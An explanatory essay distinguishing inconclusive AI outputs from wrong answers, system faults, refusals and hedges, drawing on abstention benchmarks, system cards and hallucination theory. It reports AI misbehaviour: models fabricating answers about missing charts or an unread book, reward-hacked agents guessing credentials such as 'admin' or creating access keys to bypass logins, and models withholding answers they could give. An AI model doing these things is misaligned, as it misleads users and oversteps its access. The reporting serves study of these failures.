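# Distinguishing inconclusive outputs from errors and refusals in AI systems

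## What an inconclusive output is

An inconclusive output is a report by an AI system that it cannot yet give a reliable answer, along with what is missing or unresolved. It differs from a refusal because the request is acceptable, and from an error because the software is running. The system lacks something the answer depends on, such as a document, the meaning of an ambiguous word, or the result of an unfinished check. The term applies mainly to language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and to agents, which are language models that can also use tools such as search, files and email. Both can generate fluent text even without the facts, so a reply to a question they cannot yet settle looks like any other reply unless it is marked as inconclusive.

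Researchers usually study inconclusive outputs as part of abstention, which means withholding an answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. A bare "I don't know" is an abstention, and it becomes an inconclusive output when it also includes what would change the result.

### One request and five replies

In an invented case, a clerk in an accounts department asks an assistant whether a new invoice would break the spending cap in a supplier contract. The assistant has the invoice, the record of earlier payments and the contract, except for page 7, which did not load. The contract's main text mentions a yearly cap, but the amount is in a schedule on page 7.

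The assistant might reply, "No, the invoice stays within the cap." This is a fabricated answer, because nothing on the pages that loaded supports it. If the schedule on page 7 is generous enough, the answer is true by luck. Otherwise it is also a wrong answer, meaning a false one, and the clerk approves a payment that breaches the contract. The clerk should check the contract in either case but can't tell that from the reply.

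The screen might instead show "Request timed out" and nothing about the invoice. This is a system fault. The clerk should try again, and call whoever maintains the system if it keeps happening.

A refusal might read, "Your account is not cleared for this supplier's terms, so I can't answer." Trying again or looking for page 7 would not help, so the clerk should take the question to a colleague who has clearance.

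An output can also be hedged, as in "The invoice is probably within the cap, but contracts can be complex, so you may want to verify this." The warning could apply to any question about any contract. The clerk can reread the whole document or ignore the warning, and a busy clerk will probably ignore it.

The inconclusive output reads: "This is not settled yet because the cap amount is in the schedule on page 7, which did not load. The invoice and the payments to date are here, so only page 7 is missing." The clerk reloads page 7 and asks again.

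### Three tests

Three questions separate these outcomes. Could the system answer reliably with what it has? May it answer? And what would change the outcome?

| Outcome | Could it answer? | May it answer? | What would change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Perhaps not; or it had enough and slipped | Yes | A correction, once somebody notices |
| System fault | Unknown until the machinery works | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | A retry or a repair |
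| Refusal | Makes no difference | No | A different rule, requester or request |
| Hedge | The reply leaves it open | Yes | The reply does not name it |
| Inconclusive output | Not yet | Yes | The item it names: here, page 7 |

Existing research already draws much of this distinction in terms of ability and permission. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines safety refusal as declining a harmful or disallowed request even when the model can comply, and abstention as the case where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. The paper also finds that the two differ, though not completely, in the model's internal activity. Its definitions leave out what would change the outcome, and without that test an inconclusive output can't be distinguished from an unhelpful non-answer.

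A single request can fail on ability and permission at once. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image, which the model cannot draw and should not draw even if it could. The paper concludes that no natural set of categories is mutually exclusive. In practice, it helps to settle permission first. If the clerk has no clearance and page 7 is also missing, the right output is a refusal rather than a request for page 7, because the clerk would still lack clearance after supplying it.

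"Permission" can refer to access or to rules about what an assistant may answer. If the assistant has no login for the contract archive, it is in an inconclusive state, because no rule forbids the answer and a login would let it reach the document. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It classifies the reasons models give for not complying, and puts missing access and missing tools under capacity, separate from policy and ethics.

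### Two meanings of "error"

Engineers call a timeout an error, but most other people use the word for a false statement. A timeout is normally logged with an error code, while a fabricated answer arrives as an ordinary successful reply. A team that watches only its error log will therefore miss the assistant's false claim that the invoice is within the cap. "Wrong answer" and "system fault" are clearer terms than "error".

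The border between a system fault and an inconclusive output is less clear, because page 7 failing to load is itself a fault. The classification depends on how the whole request ends. If the failed page stops the whole request and the clerk gets a timeout, the request ended in a system fault. If the assistant continues, works out that the failed page contained the cap, and reports this, the request ended inconclusively. If page 7 contained only signatures, the assistant should answer the question as usual.

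*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats faults this way, as one more reason why an agent may be unable to finish properly. The benchmark tests whether agents hold back when they should, and it lists tool failure among eight situations that call for this, along with missing parameters, ambiguous actions and conflicting evidence.

Refusals can also appear as errors. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases the API returned an error because a safety filter had blocked the request. Software that treats every such error as a glitch will resend the request, which is the wrong response to a refusal.

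### What can leave a question open

In the strict logical sense, a set of premises is inconclusive about a statement when it entails neither the statement nor its negation. The pages the assistant has read are compatible with a schedule that puts the invoice over the cap and with one that does not, so they entail neither answer. This relation between the evidence and the claim holds regardless of how confident the model is. The definition fits the missing-page case well, but it covers only some of the ways an acceptable request can stall.

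The most obvious cause of an inconclusive output is missing input. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that is asked whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot answers that it is dry, although it has never visited the bathroom and so lacks the information to answer. Such questions seem to be common. In the same study, 50 people watched first-person videos of indoor spaces and wrote 500 questions for a robot, and 32.4% of the questions lacked the context needed for an answer.

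An ambiguous request stalls for another reason, which is that it contains no single claim to test. For example, the supplier may have two contracts, each with a cap, and the clerk did not say which one they meant. The system cannot resolve this by reading more, so it has to ask the clerk. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls a missing required detail a specification gap and recommends that the agent ask a clarifying question that names the missing field.

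Evidence can also conflict. Suppose page 7 loads and gives one cap, an amendment gives another, and neither is dated. Somebody with authority over the contract then has to decide which document governs. Agents handle such conflicts badly. Liu and colleagues tested agents on pairs of tasks that differed in a single detail, so that the agent should complete one and hold back on the other. An agent scored only if it got both right. Across 17 models, agents averaged 28% on pairs with conflicting evidence and 67% on pairs where a necessary tool was missing, presumably because a missing tool is easier to notice than a disagreement between two documents.

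Sometimes a check is still running. For example, the assistant has asked the finance system for today's payments and has not yet received a reply. Nobody needs to supply anything, so the remedy is to wait. The nearest published category is Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's "verification gap", in which the agent cannot confirm something it needs to know before the next step. They recommend a simple pause.

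The last cause is exhausted effort. For example, an assistant reading a contract with hundreds of pages of amendments might reach its limit on time or money halfway through. The answer may well follow from documents it already has, but it hasn't worked the answer out yet. A larger budget or a narrower question would help. None of the classifications discussed here includes this cause, probably because most of them sort requests, and whether effort runs out depends on the particular attempt.

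Separating these causes is useful because it shows who, if anyone, needs to act next. The clerk can supply a missing page or explain an ambiguous phrase, but a contract manager has to settle a conflict between documents. If a check is still running, the clerk only has to wait. If the budget has run out, someone has to agree to pay for more.

A related case arises when the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice instead of asking about it. The assistant may know everything it needs to and still lack approval for that specific payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this an authority gap, and advise the agent to stop, state the consequences and request approval. This resembles a refusal because the assistant lacks permission. It also resembles an inconclusive output because the assistant says what would let it proceed, although the uncertainty is about whether to act rather than about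 the facts.

### Unanswerable questions and questions beyond the model

An inconclusive output implies that something could still settle the question, which is not true of some questions. If the contract has no spending cap, the complete answer to whether the invoice exceeds it is that there is no cap, and asking the clerk for more documents would be a mistake. Whether the supplier's invoices will exceed a cap five years from now is unanswerable for a different reason: the facts do not exist yet.

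An unanswerable question, in the sense used here, is one that no further effort by this system can settle, so whether a question is unanswerable depends on the system. A model on its own can't answer a question about last week's news, but for the same model with a search tool, the news is a missing input that it can fetch. Von Recum and colleagues divide missing information into four kinds: events after the model's training data ends, things nobody knows, facts that existed but were absent from the training data, and context the user failed to supply. They place undecided mathematical conjectures among the things nobody knows, together with future events. Under the definition used here, a price in five years' time is unanswerable because no amount of work today will reveal it, but a conjecture may not be, since more work may prove it.

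For other questions, the inputs fully determine the answer, but the model still cannot reach it. Suppose page 7 loads and the cap is a formula tied to a price index, with a series of exceptions, which the model reliably gets wrong. Von Recum and colleagues list such cases under "skills", separately from missing information. A stronger model or a competent person would change the outcome. In practice, these cases are hard to distinguish from exhausted effort. A system that has failed after an hour may have no way to determine whether a second hour would be enough, so if it reports that it would succeed with more time, it may be wrong.

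### How much doubt, and about what

If the assistant replies that the invoice is 60% likely to be within the cap, that is better than a hedge because it gives the amount of doubt, and a clerk who has to decide on the spot can use it. But the probability doesn't identify what would remove the doubt, which could come from the missing page, which takes a minute to reload, or from next year's prices, which nobody can look up.

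This example illustrates two measures that are very common in this field. The clerk asks the assistant ten questions about various contracts. The documents contain the answers to seven, but a page is missing for each of the other three.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Suppose the assistant answers all ten questions and attaches 60% confidence to each. If six answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk still can't tell which six. Real models often fall well short of perfect calibration. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), models asked to state their confidence gave the maximum value for more than 73% of predictions, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

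Suppose the assistant may now withhold answers. It abstains on two of the three questions with a missing page, fabricates an answer to the third, and abstains on another question it would have got right. That last abstention is a false inconclusive, a report that no answer is possible when the system had what it needed. Of its seven answers, five are right. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers instead of abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, collects the usual formulas. Reliable accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given. Effective reliability is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions.

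| Behaviour | Answers given | Right | Coverage | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Withholds three answers | 7 | 5 | 70% | 71% | 0.3 |
| Answers only the three easiest | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% | 0.3 |

A system can score high on reliable accuracy by answering almost nothing, so coverage has to be reported alongside it. Effective reliability gives the same score to the assistant that answers seven questions and the one that answers three, although most clerks would surely prefer one over the other. None of these figures depends on what a withheld reply contained, so "I don't know" and "page 7 did not load" count the same.

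### How researchers sort non-answers

Wen and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, which puts refusal and inability in the same category. They distinguish three perspectives on why a model might abstain: the query may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know; the model may have too little knowledge or confidence; or an answer may conflict with human values, for instance by compromising someone's safety or privacy.

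They define a refusal function *r(x, y)* for a query *x* and a draft response *y*. It combines three values between 0 and 1: *a(x)* for how answerable the query is, *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence, and *h* for agreement with human values, which the system can check on the query alone or on the query and response together. If any of the three values is 0, then *r* = 1 and the system abstains completely. If all are 1, then *r* = 0 and it answers. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the values, which can produce partial abstention, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then guesses.

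This is a sensible rule for when to withhold an answer, but *r* is a single number and does not show which of the three values produced it. In the survey's examples, "What causes the symptoms?", with no symptoms given, comes out as 1, and so does a request for help with sexual exploitation. Only the first should get a follow-up question. Wen and colleagues write that a system should treat abstention as a stage towards getting more information, by asking the user or retrieving documents, but their formula has no term for this next step.

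CoCoNot, an influential dataset that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, has finer categories. It sorts requests that a model should not straightforwardly fulfil into five types: incomplete requests, unsupported requests (which exceed the model's capabilities), indeterminate requests, humanizing requests (which treat the model as a person) and requests with safety concerns. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) counted 6,526 prompts in the pool they used, of which 2,596 raised safety concerns and about 60% did not. They regroup the categories by the reason for not complying. Unsupported and humanizing requests become capability limits, and incomplete and indeterminate ones become underspecification. They still call all of these cases refusal or non-compliance.

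The missing page fits awkwardly into such schemes. The clerk's request is complete and only the assistant's copy of the contract is missing a page, so CoCoNot's "incomplete" category doesn't quite fit, though it seems the closest. The classification by Li and colleagues puts the missing page under capacity, together with replies in which a model says it has no body or feelings, although the clerk can remove only the first of these limits by reloading a page.

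Benchmarks for agents also mix these categories in their scores. Liu and colleagues count either an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as correct abstention. An agent that stops work without giving either one fails, and this happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained.

*RefusalBench* comes closer to testing for the cause. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that models could answer from a supplied text and made them unanswerable by altering the question or the text. They introduced six kinds of problem: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, a mismatch in the level of detail, and a request for opinion where the text had only facts. A model had to return the code for the problem. All the codes begin with "REFUSE", but the benchmark measures whether a model withholds an answer when it should separately from whether it identifies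 the right reason. GPT-4o, an older model by then, missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for withholding on the single-document version. It also withheld answers to more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it identified the right reason 54.1% of the time.

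## Why AI products default to plausible answers

In an ordinary chat, the usual failure is that the model writes an answer even though something is missing, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's failure on *RefusalBench*. The proposed explanations are the text a model learns from, the scores developers try to raise, the graders that judge replies during training, and the product around the model. They are compatible, but each fits only part of the evidence.

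### Questions about missing images

OpenAI tested for this failure by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, so that the only reliable reply was that the chart was missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, reports that 87% of replies from its predecessor, o3, were deceptive. OpenAI calls a reply deceptive when it misrepresents what the model did, whatever the reason, and in this test that meant answering as though the chart had been there. The company ran similar tests with broken browsing tools and obstructed coding tasks.

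| Test | o3, deceptive replies | GPT-5 (reasoning version), deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI changed the training between the two models. It gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with tools disabled or key content cut from the request, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish. The tests in the table closely resemble those training tasks. AbstentionBench, a public collection of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, seems less similar to them, and GPT-5 improved much less on it. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

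The nearest figures from 2026 come from different tests, so they show a rough level rather than a trend. Anthropic's safety reporting covers "input hallucinations" separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, defines these as cases where a model claims tools it does not have or invents the content of missing inputs. On prompts that referred to missing context, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 as honest 91.8% of the time and Claude Mythos 93.8%. On prompts that asked for an unavailable tool, the scores were 89.5% and 84.8%. The models therefore still hallucinated this way in roughly 6% to 15% of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 does so less often than earlier models.

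OpenAI's latest test removes a model's search tool and checks whether the final message mentions that the tool is missing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting, which puts Astra's rate below 10%. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions its products use to discourage such omissions, so the rate in ChatGPT may be even lower.

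### What pretraining contributes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that this stage pushes a model towards false statements even if the training text contains none. Most of the research team worked at OpenAI.

The proof compares writing with judging. Divide all plausible texts into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts, at the frequencies they have in the training distribution, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge on this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Mark a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then says:

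generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Generation error is the share of the model's output that is false, and judging error is the share of wrong verdicts on the test. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a verdict can be wrong. The judge may accept an error, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error's weight in the test is only 1/(2|*E*|), so the model generates it with at least twice that probability. The judge may also reject a valid text because the model gives it too low a probability. A calibrated model must still place about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid text below the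 threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together these texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model learned nothing from its training text about when a certain person was born, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one. The judge is therefore wrong on half the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is twice one half, less 1/364, which is 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

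Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model can judge a sentence it has never seen, but no pattern reveals a person's birthday. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator developed by Alan Turing. Someone who records wildlife and has seen many species only once should expect to keep finding new ones, and the share of one-off sightings estimates how often that will happen. Similarly, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many others never appeared.

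The 20% floor is approximate because the exact floor subtracts three terms: δ, a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, the last two terms total roughly one percentage point, which lowers the floor from 20% to 19%. With a million examples, they total more than 12 points, and the floor drops below 8%.

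The result also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random, independent of every other answer and possible to write in only one way. It further assumes that the questions in training come from the same distribution as the questions people ask later. Kalai and colleagues call this match unrealistic but expect more errors without it. The result also assumes that the training text contains no errors, which again favours the model.

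The most important assumption is that δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration, is small. Pretraining pushes δ down, since a model that could predict better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down has not finished learning. But a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors and have a very large δ. Later training can move a model in that direction, which is why OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), can reject the idea that such errors are inevitable.

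The theory fits what models get right and wrong reasonably well. They rarely miss a country's capital, which appears very often in training text, and Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between errors and one-off facts. References to books and articles are harder to explain, because authors, publishers and libraries repeat them in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models that represent such facts poorly. The theory allows for this because it sets only a lower bound on the error rate, but that also means frequent repetition of a fact does not guarantee that a model will get it right.

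*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, states that the analysis also covers models that reason or search. The cap on the clerk's missing page is as arbitrary as a birthday, and no training text contains it because the contract is private, so any amount the assistant supplies will be a guess. The absence of page 7 from the prompt is different because a model can check for it, and GPT-5's results on missing charts suggest that training can teach models to do so. Pretraining explains why a model so easily produces a plausible cap, but it explains less well why the assistant still gives one to the clerk after all the later training.

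### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues answer that second question by arguing that developers keep grading models as if on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model has probability *q* of guessing right. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *q* is above zero, even for a birthday, where *q* is 1 in 365.

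Under this scoring, the assistant that answered all ten of the clerk's contract questions gets six points, and the one that withheld three answers gets five.

The paper's example with real models uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many obscure. The researchers compared o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, with its successor GPT-5-mini. They then ran both again with a prompt line stating that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

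| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary setting, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score in the ordinary setting did not reflect less knowledge. Guessing led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but fewer than one in ten of those extra answers was right, which made them nearly worthless to a user. OpenAI's 2025 figures were somewhat different, at 24% right for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-mini, but the pattern was the same.

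Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. The benchmarks include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, the software repair tasks of SWE-bench and the 2,500 expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives a little. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration alongside accuracy, but this would not reveal the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

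The survey covers a small sample of ten benchmarks, deliberately chosen from the best-known tests, and the leaderboards date from mid-2025. Other tests do reward abstention, including a bias test on one of the same organisation's leaderboards where "I don't know" is often the correct option. The survey's argument is that a few such tests carry little weight when the best-known ones all favour answering over abstaining.

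The researchers also tested a simple safeguard against wrong answers on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy dropped for the other three models too, so a team that chose by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question.

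This explanation is weakest where it links scores to developers' decisions. The paper shows that accuracy rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how much developers rely on accuracy when they choose what to train and release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on this test, and Anthropic already reports a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

Even so, some recent models have moved in the direction the explanation predicts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims, and testers found a surprising number of cases where it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions asked without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score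 hardly changes. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would show an improvement in both cases.

### Graders that prefer a finished reply

Most requests have no answer key. For these, developers train a model on judgments of which reply is better, made by people or by a second model that stands in for them. If the judges prefer replies that look complete, the model learns to produce them, and reporting a missing page makes a reply look less complete.

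WildBench, the only benchmark in the survey that gives some credit for uncertainty, shows how a grading rule can unintentionally favor a made-up answer over an admission of failure. A language model grades each reply out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. A grader that follows them literally could give "page 7 did not load" a 4 and an invented cap a 6.

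Graders can also favor longer answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model graders sometimes accept long wrong solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI warns that HealthBench, its test of health advice, can reward longer replies because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI now corrects for this, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 on the version for clinicians, where its replies averaged 3,818 characters. Inconclusive outputs are usually short, so any grader with this bias puts them at a disadvantage.

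A model's score can also improve while the model gets worse at asking for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asks for context much less than GPT-5.2 in health conversations, which OpenAI lists as a weakness when information may be missing. Yet the score on the consensus version of HealthBench rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, while replies became about a quarter longer. The score on the main version fell by 0.8 points. The report does not attribute the change to preference training, so these results are evidence only that a score can fail to reflect this kind of weakness.

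Anthropic found a more direct case in its own training data. Some tasks for Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen, but the prompt supplied no password. The model should have reported that the task needed a login, but the scoring favoured runs in which it guessed common credentials such as "admin" or created new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic then built a separate test on similar tasks, and all of its released models tried to guess a login in every run. An audit found that about half of the company's computer-use training environments rewarded some form of cheating or allowed it. Anthropic has withdrawn those environments from future training until it can repair them.

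This is the clearest evidence that training can teach a model to invent a missing requirement, and it comes from automatic scoring of tasks rather than from human preferences. The login tasks were only a small part of the training mix, so they may not fully explain the behaviour. Preference training can also have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that several methods of this kind reduce false statements, including common misconceptions. The outcome seems to depend on what the graders reward, and OpenAI's impossible tasks for GPT-5 support the same conclusion.

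### Files and searches that fail silently

In the cases so far, the model had some sign that something was wrong, but often the software around it removes any such sign. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists typical cases: a scanned PDF that contains pictures of text but no text, a file that the system cuts off at a length limit, and a link that leads to a login page. The model then receives an empty or shortened input with no error attached. The essay, which carries the byline of the AI model Claude, is more useful for identifying these mechanisms than for showing how common they are.

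In the contract, the software might drop page 7 and join page 6 to page 8. A careful assistant could still detect the gap, because the main text refers to a schedule that is missing from the file. If the software also dropped the clause that mentions the schedule, the remaining text would read like a contract with no cap, and even a perfectly trained model would have no evidence that anything was missing.

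Silent failure can't explain o3's results, though, because the questions were about a chart that was visibly missing from the prompt. Error messages don't fully solve the problem either. Earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable, so OpenAI built exercises for GPT-5 with broken tools, some of which returned error codes.

A search can fail more subtly by returning something close to what the user wanted. In 2026 one tester looked for a text that no model had been trained on and chose *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. It had a print run of 2,000 copies and, as far as the tester could find, no digital edition. The tester told GPT-5.6 Sol that they had just read the chapter on Fry's time as a teacher in Durham, and asked what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricket.

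The model found school records online that put Fry in the cricket team. It then called the book's description "slightly generous" and explained why the biographer might have flattered his subject. Its account bore no relation to the book. The tester tried every reasoning level from light to extra high, and the model never disclosed that it had no access to the text.

The tester then added a request for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. One reply, at the low setting, now disclosed that it could not access the text. The others kept much the same claims but described them as "cautious" or "tentative", so fabricated answers were presented as hedged ones. This was one question about one book, and OpenAI has since released a model that does better when search is unavailable. But in the *Doctor Fry* case, search was working and returned real facts about the right man. A product that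 checks only whether a search returned anything would have recorded a success.

### Forms that demand a value

Many businesses use models to fill in records rather than to chat. An accounts form might have a "within cap" field that accepts only yes or no, and some systems enforce this by blocking any other output. An assistant that has correctly found that page 7 is missing then has nowhere to record this, and whichever value it enters will look like every other value in the column.

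Multiple-choice benchmarks without an "I don't know" option also require an answer, so the problem arises in testing as well as in use. Form designers can fix it, mostly without changing the model, by allowing an empty field with a reason or adding a separate status field for other software to read.

A forced value also does more damage than the same guess in a chat. A clerk who reads "No, the invoice stays within the cap" can ask what the answer is based on, but a payment system that receives "yes" in a field will probably release the money without checking.

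### The commercial case for always answering

Users notice a non-answer immediately and may well count it against the product, while a fabricated answer looks like good service until somebody checks it, possibly weeks later and in another department. Developers who watch user reactions therefore see the damage from non-answers much sooner than the damage from fabrications. Some of those reactions also influence how the product behaves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it trained the component that chooses between fast and slow models partly on which replies users preferred and when they switched models, although it also used measured correctness.

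Developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests and treat a high rate as a defect, which is sensible for actual refusals. But a grader that cannot distinguish a refusal from a statement that the model can't answer yet could count the report about page 7 as an unnecessary refusal. A team working to lower the refusal rate would then train the model not to give this useful reply.

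The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested also adds expense and delay. It needs two answers and a comparison, so the company pays for three model runs instead of one and the user waits longer. This is a real objection to checking every factual claim, but a much weaker one to checking for missing inputs, since ordinary software can count the pages of a contract for almost nothing.

Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher, concluded in 2025 that an assistant that often replied "I don't know" would drive its users away. This prediction is plausible. Someone who asks for a film recommendation or a first draft loses little from a wrong guess and gains nothing from a lecture on uncertainty. If a rival always answers, many people will presumably switch to it.

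One reply is that "often" may overstate the problem. According to OpenAI, GPT-5-mini abstains on 52% of SimpleQA, but the test's factual questions are so hard that even when a model guesses, it gets only about a fifth of them right. Many tasks people give an assistant, such as rewriting a letter, don't depend on obscure facts.

Another reply is that Xing's argument concerns a bare "I don't know". A message that names page 7 gives the clerk a task that takes a minute. OpenAI sells its newest model partly on such a compromise. According to the product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions.

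The compromise concedes part of Xing's point, since the assistant still carries on by default when a gap is small. The difficulty is then deciding which gaps are "consequential". Kalai and colleagues draw a similar distinction between inventing a meaning for an acronym and inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. People may want a product that always answers when the question is about an acronym. The elevator limit is more like the clerk's payment, where a user who leaves because the assistant asked for page 7 costs the company less than one who stays and pays the wrong invoice, provided the company hears about the invoice.

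### Different causes, different repairs

Gaps in the training text don't seem to be the main problem, because giving models more facts, through search and access to documents, would fix only some cases. Extra facts should help with birthdays. They would not have helped with *Doctor Fry*, because no search could reach the book, and they don't help with a contract that the user has already tried to supply.

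If scores and graders cause this behaviour, developers should be able to change it by rewarding honest non-answers, without adding any knowledge. OpenAI's results with GPT-5 support this for missing charts, but the much smaller gain on AbstentionBench suggests that such training may have to cover each kind of gap separately. Predictably, a model rewarded for abstaining may also abstain when it has the information it needs to answer.

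The product explanation predicts that neither of these repairs will fix the remaining cases, because the model never receives the signal it would need to act on. A developer can test this by running each request with a lost page twice, adding a line to one version of the prompt stating, for example, that page 7 failed to load. If the fabricated answers disappear with the added line, the software that dropped the page is at fault, and an engineer can fix it without retraining the model. If they persist, the model needs different training. Where a form accepts only yes or no, the model will guess in both versions until somebody changes the form.

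## The case for a best estimate with stated confidence

A guess does less harm when the reader knows how likely it is to be right. One response to fabricated answers is therefore to have the assistant still give its best estimate, but state how confident it is and leave the decision to the user. If this worked well enough, nobody would need a separate inconclusive state.

### Why an estimate can beat a non-answer

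Suppose the supplier charges a $100 late fee unless the clerk pays today, and breaching the cap would cost $1,000. Waiting costs $100 for certain. Paying costs, on average, $1,000 times the chance that the invoice is over the cap, so paying is cheaper only if the invoice is more than 90% likely to be within the cap. If a breach costs just $200, paying is cheaper above 50%. A clerk who hears "60% likely to be within the cap" should therefore wait in the first case and pay in the second, but couldn't work out which choice is cheaper in either case after hearing only that the question isn't settled.

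Withholding answers also requires a cut-off. If a developer sets it at 70%, the system reports "not settled" both for an answer with a 69% chance of being right and for one with a 5% chance, but it gives an answer with a 71% chance. The developer has to pick the cut-off without knowing how much a mistake would harm each user.

People often want the guess. Someone who asks what is probably causing a rattle in their car would rather hear "most likely a loose heat shield" than nothing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* provide some evidence of this in describing a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats", a change OpenAI attributes to user feedback. But this only partly supports the case for estimates, because users apparently disliked the caveats too, and a guess without its caveat was the original problem.

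### Training a model to state its confidence

A percentage is useful only if it is accurate, and models tend to overstate theirs. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, makes this worse when the reward depends only on being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a different reward, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and receives:

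reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

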